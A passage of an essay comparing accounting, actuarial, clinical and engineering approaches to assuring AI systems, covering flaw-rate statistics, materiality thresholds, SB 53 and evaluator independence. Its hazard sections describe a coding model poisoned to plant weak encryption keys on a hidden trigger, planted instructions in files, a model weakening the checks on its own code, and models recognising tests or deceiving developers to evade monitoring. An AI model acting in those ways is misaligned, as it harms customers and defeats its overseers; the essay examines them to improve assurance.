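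Clinicians also keep watching a treatment after approval. Xiaoxuan Liu, who led the work on CONSORT-AI, later worked with Glocker and other colleagues on a method for doing this with AI systems, set out in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). They argue for considering the worst mistake a system could make, not only its best performance. They suggest analysing its errors for patterns, testing it on subgroups, and trying to make it fail. They also count a correct answer as an error if the system clearly reached it in a faulty way, because the system is likely to fail later. For example, a system might learn to diagnose skin cancer from the marks that surgeons draw on the skin.

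Subgroup testing would suit the coding model, because its average results could look excellent even if it wrote dangerous code in an old programming language that few of the trial's jobs used. The error rate from before release would also give users a baseline for later results. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share this work, because users cannot change the algorithm but can change where they use it. A bank could keep the model away from its payment software. Hospital staff could withdraw an AI tool based on an audit's results, as Liu points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*.

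### Hazards first

An engineer would first rewrite the claim "will not insert hidden flaws" to specify which flaws, in what kind of software, and with what access to the customer's systems. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims of this kind because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

The engineer then lists the ways in which the model could cause harm, and chooses tests and analysis for each. Analysis means working out from the design what could happen, including in situations that nobody has tried. A short version of the list might look like this:

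| Hazard | Test | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mistake opens a security hole | Set tasks with known traps and inspect the code | Scan the code for patterns known to be unsafe |
| Instructions hidden in a file lead the model to add a flaw | Plant such instructions and see whether the model follows them | Work out which files the model can read and change |
| Tampered training data makes the model add a flaw when it meets a certain trigger | Try likely triggers | Trace where the training data came from |
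| The model weakens the checks that would catch its flaws | Set tasks in which it could do so | Establish whether it has permission to edit the checks |

Failure mode and effects analysis is a common way to decide what to work on first. A team maps the process, lists the possible failures, and scores each for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually out of ten. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number. In a worked example for medical AI, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a faulty prediction from an unreliable model 3 for probability, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, for a priority number of 240. A faulty prediction from broken hardware gets only 5, because it is rare and staff would almost certainly notice it. Hidden flaws in code would, almost by definition, score near the top for detection.

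The scores are still guesses, even after they are multiplied together. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* questions whether they are valid. Liu and colleagues borrowed the technique for their medical audit, but warn that its results can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. They value it mainly for making people think through what could go wrong, which seems about right. Engineers can then assemble the results into a safety case.

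### The arithmetic of clean trials

Whichever profession leads, someone will probably have to run the model many times and count the flaws. What can the tester conclude after finding none in *n* runs?

Let *p* be the true chance that the model inserts a flaw in any one task. The chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 5%, the chance of 59 clean tasks in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who sees 59 clean trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the flaw rate is below 5%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate after *n* clean trials is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* clean trials to show that the flaw rate is below *p*.

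| Claim about the flaw rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 |
| Under 1% | 299 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| Under 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a run this clean would happen at most one time in twenty. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound.

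These figures also assume that the trials reveal no flaws. If one turns up, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total, with no other flaw, to support "under 1 in 100,000".

Even that rate may be too high for a widely used product. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a customer who gave the model 100,000 tasks a year would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one hidden flaw that year. If all customers together gave it a million tasks a day, they would receive about ten a day.

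The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they have the same mix of tasks as real use. A tester who rewords each of 500 tasks 600 times has 300,000 trials, but a model that handles one version of a task safely will probably handle the others safely too, so the number of independent trials is much closer to 500. A test set full of short exercises is weak evidence about a model that edits large, old banking systems, because the tasks are too different. Attackers make the second assumption even harder to meet, because they look for inputs that ordinary use would almost never produce.

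The strength of the evidence also depends on who decides whether each trial was clean. If reviewers miss half of all hidden flaws, the tester needs about 600,000 trials instead of 300,000, and perhaps nobody knows the miss rate. At an hour of expert time per trial, checking 300,000 trials would take roughly 170 years of full-time work. Automated checking takes much less expert time, but it may be worst at finding the best-hidden flaws.

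### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers the software that controls aircraft. The requirement might be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to run the software for about 1.1 million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

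Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, watch the failure rate fall, and project the trend forwards. For one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

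The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. This works very well if the versions fail independently, but experiments suggested that they do not. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The same problem probably arises when one AI model reviews another's code. The review should catch some flaws, but those the first model misses are likely to be hard for the second to detect too.

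Littlewood and Strigini used a different argument to reach much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. They calculated that if an observer knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only 50%. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first see a billion. The alternative is to start with strong prior confidence in the program, but to expect a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand, the observer would essentially have to expect them before the test began.

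Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a developer's good record can justify. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten safe coding models in a row would give the eleventh a 92% chance of being safe, which is encouraging but far too low to support a claim about one-in-a-million events. The calculation also assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no convincing measure of similarity between software products. A new AI model may differ from the last one in ways that even its developer has not identified.

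Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Long service can reveal such faults, but only once they cause an error. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception to their argument for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss the chance to reduce risk. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but,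 according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

Computing has also become far cheaper since 1993. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a coding model at once. Three billion trials, if all were clean, would be enough for "under 1 in a billion", and at a cent each they would cost $30 million, which a large company could pay. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this kind of progress and point out that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they argue that as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test set-up is sound and whether the judge of right and wrong answers is reliable. For the coding model, a better way of finding hidden flaws would therefore add much more than the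 three-billionth clean trial.

Fixes and updates make it harder to rely on earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the software needs another long run without failure before anyone can trust it. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. After spending a year on 300,000 trials, a tester might have good evidence about a model that customers no longer use.

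Littlewood and Strigini want people to keep using numbers. If the evidence cannot support the required failure rate, they say, society can keep the system out of use, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly accept a weaker requirement. They object to certifying the system on lesser evidence, such as a list of good practices, and treating that as proof that it meets the original failure rate.

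### A flaw that could escape all four

Suppose someone tampered with the coding model's training data, and it now chooses a weak encryption key whenever a file mentions a little-known brand of payment terminal. The code works normally, and nobody exploits the weakness for two years.

As with the release approvals, the accountant could find every document in order even though the product is bad. Tracing customers' security fixes back to the model could expose the flaw, but there are no fixes to trace for two years.

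The actuary has no losses to count because the new model has no history and its predecessor's record predates the tampering. Widening the range would be sensible, but the actuary has no data to show how wide it should be.

The clinician's trial could even find that the model outperforms the human programmers. That result would be correct for the outcome measured, which was exploitable flaws within 90 days. It would give no information about flaws that take two years to surface, or about slower harms that the researchers never chose to measure, such as programmers losing the skill to check the code.

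The engineer has the best chance of catching this flaw before release, because triggers are on the list of hazards. But the engineer would test only the triggers that someone had thought of, and this brand of terminal is obscure. If nobody had listed tampered training data as a hazard, the engineer would not have tested for it at all.

The four professions could help one another. The clinician could use the engineer's list to choose better outcomes to measure, and the accountant could check whether the company's records of its training data are complete, which might reveal the tampering directly. Littlewood and Strigini agree that combining different kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, but they calculate that the gain is usually modest. It would be smaller if everyone had relied on the same test results from the developer.

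## How serious must a fault be before it counts?

An assurer who looks hard enough will nearly always find something wrong, so each profession needs a threshold for deciding which faults should change its conclusion. Accountants call theirs materiality. The other three professions have their own thresholds, and the four can disagree about whether the same fault matters.

### Five per cent, and the exceptions

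In accounting, a misstatement is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Standards don't set a fixed number for this. For a profitable company, auditors commonly start at about 5% of pre-tax profit, so a company that earned $100 million before tax would have a threshold of about $5 million. They then set a lower working threshold, called performance materiality, often at 50% to 75% of the first figure, because small errors, including ones the auditors never find, can add up to a material misstatement.

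In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99), published in 1999, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, warned against relying on the percentage alone. The bulletin considers a company whose managers and auditor judged errors that inflated net income by 4% to be immaterial because they were under 5%. The SEC staff disagreed, and accepted 5% only as a first step. A smaller error may still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, earns managers a bonus or conceals an unlawful transaction. Small deliberate errors also deserve suspicion, since managers who adjust the figures presumably think investors will care about the result. One error cannot cancel another either. If a company materially overstates its revenue, the accounts mislead readers even when equally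 overstated expenses leave profit unchanged.

These exceptions transfer well to AI. An error of half a percentage point in an evaluation score may be trivial, unless the correct score would have stopped the release. But this is an analogy, because the SEC staff wrote SAB 99 for financial statements and did not intend it as definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts (Federal Register, 1999).

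According to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024), experts in the field still approved of SAB 99 after 25 years, though some thought people might need better training in applying it. Managers can also use judgement in their company's favour, often arguing that an error well above 5% is immaterial because profit was unusually low that year.

Auditors of financial reporting grade weak controls separately from wrong figures. A control deficiency is a weakness that could let a misstatement through. A significant deficiency is serious enough to merit the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through. The grade depends on what could happen, so a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct. SOC 2 reports do not use these grades,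 but they would suit the release approvals described earlier. One late signature would probably be a deficiency. Letting any engineer release an untested model without approval would be closer to a material weakness, even if nobody had yet done it.

### Insurers, patients and aircraft

Under American actuarial standards, much as in accounting, an omission or misstatement is material if it could influence an intended user's decision. The actuary's user is often easier to identify than the accountant's, since it may be one insurer's board or its regulator. An actuary who signs an opinion on an American property insurer's reserves must also state the materiality threshold in dollars and explain it. The threshold could be the loss that would reduce the insurer's capital to the level at which the regulator steps in.

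The best-known solvency threshold is the 1-in-200-year standard in the European Union's Solvency II rules. An insurer must hold enough capital that the chance of losing more than that amount over the next 12 months is at most 0.5%. An insurer that stayed exactly at that level would have about a 5% chance of at least one such loss in ten years, if each year were independent (1 − 0.995¹⁰). The standard limits how often losses exceed the capital but not by how much. An insurer that would fall short by €1 million in its worst years could pass, and so could one that would fall short by €10 billion. This is a serious omission for AI, where the worst outcome may be far worse than a bad one.

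Clinicians use different thresholds for benefit and harm. For benefit, the threshold is the smallest improvement that patients would consider worthwhile, which might be around ten points on a 100-point pain scale. Even if a very large trial showed beyond reasonable doubt that a drug reduces pain by two points, the drug would still be of little use.

For harm, the main category is the serious adverse event, which includes death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. "Serious" describes the outcome, so a severe headache usually does not qualify. In the United States, the sponsor of a drug trial must report a suspected reaction to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days if it is serious and unexpected, or seven days if it is also fatal or life-threatening. A single case can be enough to suspect the drug when the condition is rare and drugs are a well-known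 cause, as with some liver injuries. One heart attack among elderly patients is much weaker evidence, so the sponsor has to compare how often heart attacks occur with and without the drug.

Engineers usually put severity and likelihood in one table, and accept a failure only if it is rare enough for the harm it would do. The guidance for certifying large airliners works roughly like this:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
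|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure came from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those involved failures of aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different catastrophic failure conditions, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. They also said that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. An AI company could copy the one-in-a-billion figure, but it would have neither a comparable accident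 record nor a reasonably complete list of failures to base it on.

British safety law adds a test of cost. Employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since a 1949 case about a miner's death, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should ordinarily face, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. It considers risks below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limits, even a small risk can count if it is cheap to fix.

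### Ten a day

Suppose an AI agent handles a million payment tasks a day for businesses, and in one of every 100,000 it takes a severe unauthorised action, such as sending money to a stranger. That deviation rate is only 0.001%, but it amounts to ten such actions a day, or 3,650 a year. If the average loss is $10,000, the yearly total is $36.5 million.

An accountant testing the payment control might accept a deviation rate of up to 5%, and so could pass the control after finding no errors in 59 tasks. A random sample of that size has only about a 0.06% chance of including a bad payment. Even if the accountant checked every task, the error rate would be one five-thousandth of the limit. An accountant who knew about the ten bad payments a day should also consider the size of the losses. If one business with a $100 million profit bore them all, they would be about seven times its $5 million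 materiality threshold, and the control would probably have a material weakness. If the losses were spread across thousands of businesses, they might not be material to any of them.

For an actuary, the expected loss is ten cents a task, which an insurer can add to the price. If the bad payments are independent and each costs the same, even a 1-in-200 year would bring only about 3,800 of them, so the insurer would need less than $2 million of extra capital. The actuary would worry much more about errors that share a cause. If a faulty update raised the rate a hundredfold for one week, that week would bring 7,000 bad payments and $70 million in losses, which could threaten the insurer's solvency.

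A clinician's trial on 2,000 tasks would have about a 2% chance of including a bad payment, and might well report a worthwhile benefit with no serious harm. Once the agent was in use, the clinician would treat each bad payment like a serious adverse event and want a report on it, at least while such events were unexpected. The clinician would also ask how often human staff make bad payments. If they make one in every 50,000 tasks, the agent halves the harm, and withdrawing it would make customers worse off.

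An engineer would first choose a unit of exposure. If each task takes six minutes, the agent takes a severe unauthorised action once in 10,000 hours of operation. That rate is ten times the aviation table's limit for a major failure and 100,000 times its limit for a catastrophic one. Across all copies of the agent, it happens about every two and a half hours, which most engineers would class as frequent. The engineer would then look for a fix. If a confirmation step for new recipients would cost $2 million a year and prevent half the losses, ALARP would favour adding it, whatever the fault's classification in the table.

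All four professions would have the same facts. The percentage is the least informative way to report them because it leaves out the scale of use and the size of each loss. An assurer who found this fault should publish the daily count and the likely loss next to the rate, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

### What the law calls catastrophic

No profession has yet set an accepted materiality threshold for frontier AI companies. The nearest equivalent is in the new laws that define catastrophic risk, beginning with California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

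- more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt; or
- property losses of over $1 billion.

The model must also be doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government.

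New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) sets the threshold at "more than fifty people", although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 100, the figure in the earlier version of the act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical. Illinois will also require a yearly audit, in which the auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain each deviation (Levi and colleagues, 2026). Those explanations should help readers who would set a different threshold for substantial compliance.

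The state definitions specify how large the harm must be but not how likely. They use the word "material" without defining it, so a company must decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of 51 deaths is material. British safety engineers at least have a rough guide from the Health and Safety Executive, which suggests that the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

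SB 53 has a lower threshold for reporting incidents. A single injury can count as a "critical safety incident" if it results from a loss of control of the model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). No injury is needed if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, though deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

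The agent that makes ten bad payments a day would probably never meet the catastrophic threshold. Its losses would take about 27 years to reach $1 billion, and they would not come from a single incident. The law does not define "incident", so it is less clear how a court would treat thousands of thefts caused by one faulty update. Harm that builds up slowly across many people probably falls outside the definition too. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI audits to cover addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, neither of which is on California's list.

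A high threshold keeps the law focused on the worst dangers and reduces the number of trivial reports, but it also restricts what the state learns. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists the narrow range of harms and the high threshold among the law's limitations. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and say California still needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. A threshold that only a disaster can meet is poorly suited to gathering that evidence.

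The European Union sets no numerical threshold. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The same article sets a much lower threshold for a "serious incident" than California does, since one death or serious harm to property is enough. One of the agent's bad payments might therefore qualify if it ruined a small business. The amendments that EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, published in July 2026 left both definitions unchanged. The EU's wording can cover slow or unforeseen harms that the American laws miss, but it is harder to apply consistently. DLA Piper (2025)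 notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised them for causing confusion.

### Harm to people who never bought anything

The American and European laws count harm to anyone. The accountant's threshold usually depends on what an investor or customer would decide, so harm to other people counts only if it affects that decision. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $10 billion a year and its model helps criminals steal $100 million from people who have never used it. If the victims cannot sue successfully, the developer may lose nothing. Even if it had to repay every dollar, the cost would be 1% of its profit. SAB 99's exceptions would apply if the company had broken a regulation or concealed a crime, but much of the harm an AI model can do to strangers may involve neither.

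An assurer can partly solve this by naming the public as an intended user, which ISAE 3000 permits. But it is still hard to say which decision the report should inform, because a member of the public cannot sell the company's shares or cancel its contract.

Sustainability reporting faced the same problem with pollution. A factory could poison a river without noticeably affecting its owner's profit, so a report based on what matters to investors could leave the river out. The EU responded with "double materiality", a term that the European Commission used in its 2019 guidelines on climate reporting and that later became part of EU law. A company must report a matter if it could significantly affect the company's finances, or if the company significantly affects people or the environment. The company judges the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how widely it spreads and how hard it is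 to put right. For harms that have not happened yet, it also considers likelihood, but it must give severity priority when human rights are at stake. These criteria are quite close to an engineer's table, with the public's losses included.

The International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes global standards, did not adopt the double test. It kept to information that matters to investors, partly because its standards are meant to serve them. Companies also complained about the cost of assessing so many effects. In late 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, but they kept the double test.

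For the payment agent, double materiality would bring in losses that are too small for any one set of accounts and far too small for SB 53. It would work less well for a danger that nobody at the company had noticed, because the company assesses which effects are material and lists them, and the assurer reviews how it did so. If the company does not know that its model deceives people, it may leave deception off the list.

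## Independent of whom, and who pays?

An assurer who spots a danger that the company left off its list must still be willing to report it, even though the company usually pays for the work. Every profession calls its answer to this problem "independence", but the safeguards differ greatly. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found wide variation even among so-called third-party audits. Some people use "third-party" for consultants hired by the company, while others reserve it for outsiders with no contract.

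### Four sets of safeguards

For accountants, independence mostly means freedom from certain ties to the client. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a global code that requires independence in mind and in appearance, as a reasonable outsider would judge it. The code bars an audit firm and its audit team from owning shares in the client. They must also look for subtler threats, such as reviewing their own earlier work or growing too friendly with the client's managers. At listed companies, the lead partner must leave the audit after seven years and stay off it for five.

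America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is stricter in some ways. Congress passed it after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in one year. Auditors of listed companies may no longer keep the client's books, design its financial systems or sell it several other services, and the lead partner must rotate after five years. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, although a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of the managers.

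The strictest of these rules cover audits of accounts. For most other assurance, which would include an opinion on an AI company's safety controls, the IESBA Code requires independence but sets no fixed limit on how long a partner can serve the same client.

An insurer's appointed actuary, who signs the yearly opinion on its reserves, can be its employee, even though employment would disqualify an auditor. Legal duties and professional discipline constrain the actuary instead. An American property insurer that replaces its appointed actuary must tell the state regulator within five business days, and then report any disagreements with the former actuary from the previous two years. British law obliges some insurance actuaries to tell the regulator about serious problems. An employed actuary is less independent of the insurer than an outsider but knows it better, and these rules make it awkward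 for the insurer to dismiss an actuary for bringing bad news.

Drug companies usually pay for the trials of their own drugs, but they cannot approve the results. An ethics board must agree to the trial before it starts. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts sees the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping, while the company ordinarily does not see them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then gets the data on individual patients, repeats the main analyses and can inspect the hospitals. The company pays a fee towards this review but cannot choose a different reviewer.

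Funding still seems to affect what studies report. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often than other studies.

Engineers break independence into parts. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, separates three of them:

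- technical independence, where the checkers did not build the system and form their own view of the problem;
- managerial independence, where they decide what to examine and can report it without the developers' permission; and
- financial independence, where someone outside the development team controls their budget.

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires safety assessors to be more independent when the possible harm is greater. A separate person may be enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but the standard calls for a separate organisation if very many people could die. In aviation, however, the American regulator lets some of the manufacturers' own employees do certification work on its behalf.

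### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether client payment changes what auditors report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The more polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

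The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned auditors to the 233 at random and paid them a flat fee from a common pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges later repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. That is a modest improvement,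 but the limits and penalties had stayed the same.

Some auditors worked for factories in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new system. A few bad auditors therefore cannot explain the results, and better training or stricter licensing alone would probably not have solved the problem.

The experiment shows that an auditor's qualifications and stated independence are weak protection when the client can take its business elsewhere and nobody repeats the measurements. Most AI assurance today is closer to Gujarat's old system, which had these weaknesses, than to its new one. However, the experiment does not show that client-paid audits never work. The researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A small pollution auditor also has less to lose than a large accounting firm, which can face lawsuits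 and regular inspections.

An AI version of the new system would also be harder to run. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and get close to the true figure, but a second evaluator who reruns a test for deception may get the same wrong answer as the first if the model recognises the test.

### Advisers, customers and insurers

A firm has an obvious conflict of interest if it helps an AI company design its safety controls and then gives a favourable opinion on them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, uses this example to argue that companies must demonstrate independence, not just declare it. The large accounting firms sell both advice and assurance on AI. Their professional codes restrict them from assuring their own work, but consultancies outside the profession need not follow those codes.

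Accenture is a consultancy that helps businesses and governments use AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI company, chose it to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic believes that the money for the evaluation should come from a common pool or from government, but neither source exists yet, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly.

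Under the IESBA Code, an auditor can usually buy a client's products on ordinary terms, but must consider whether the purchases are large enough to give it a stake in the client. Accenture would have to consider this seriously if the code applied to this work. A damaging finding about Claude could embarrass Accenture, which has built part of its own business on the model. But Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, while a small evaluator might not be.

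AIUC combines even more roles. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. The article compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC.

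This is a fairly good reply, since the rating agencies did not have to cover losses on the bonds they rated. Its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Insurers cap their payments and often pass part of the risk to other insurers. Claims can also take years to arrive, while a young company needs customers now. AIUC probably has the right incentive for a common loss, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier. That incentive is much weaker for a disaster that would exceed the policy's limit, or for harm to people whom the policy does not protect.

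### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that outsiders should be able to confirm that they have. He proposed that each frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as how the finished models behaved. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan immediately.

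Anthropic already published reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomes the admission because it supports the argument that a report's length does not show how complete it is.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei's terms allow evaluators to publish their findings. The terms let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

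Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which overseers gradually adopt the outlook of the people they oversee, without any bribe or threat. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says this might happen as auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find it harder to criticise people who have become almost friends. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. The closeness that would make embedded evaluators well informed could therefore also make them lenient. Accountants would rotate the evaluators, which moves them on before they settle in but loses some of what they have learned.

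Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because some regulators station supervisors inside banks. But those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them, even where its fees help to fund them. Supervisors can still become too deferential to the banks they oversee. *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (Beim and McCurdy, 2009), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the financial crisis, concluded that the New York Fed's own supervisors had done so.

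METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as an example of a suitable evaluator, has stronger financial safeguards than Accenture. It is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers (free use of their models) in its evaluations and other work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, and free tokens are at least a small operational tie.

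The personal ties are harder to dismiss. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would fail the independence test applied to accountants. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. It adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. In the engineers' terms, METR has considerable technical and financial independence but limited managerial independence.

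Apollo Research, another evaluator, recuses staff who have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. This rule is sensible, but it would not deal with friendships or access that the company can revoke. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

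METR's access began in October 2026, and its first results tested the redaction terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss.

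METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic on one point, despite its close access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily tell which organisation was right because so much of the evidence is missing.

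Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That may be too harsh, since readers of a financial audit do not see the auditor's working papers either. But for listed companies, a regulator can inspect those papers and punish poor work. Embedded evaluators have no comparable inspector. Creating one with the power to read their unredacted files would answer much of Chiodo's objection.

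### Auditors ask for rules

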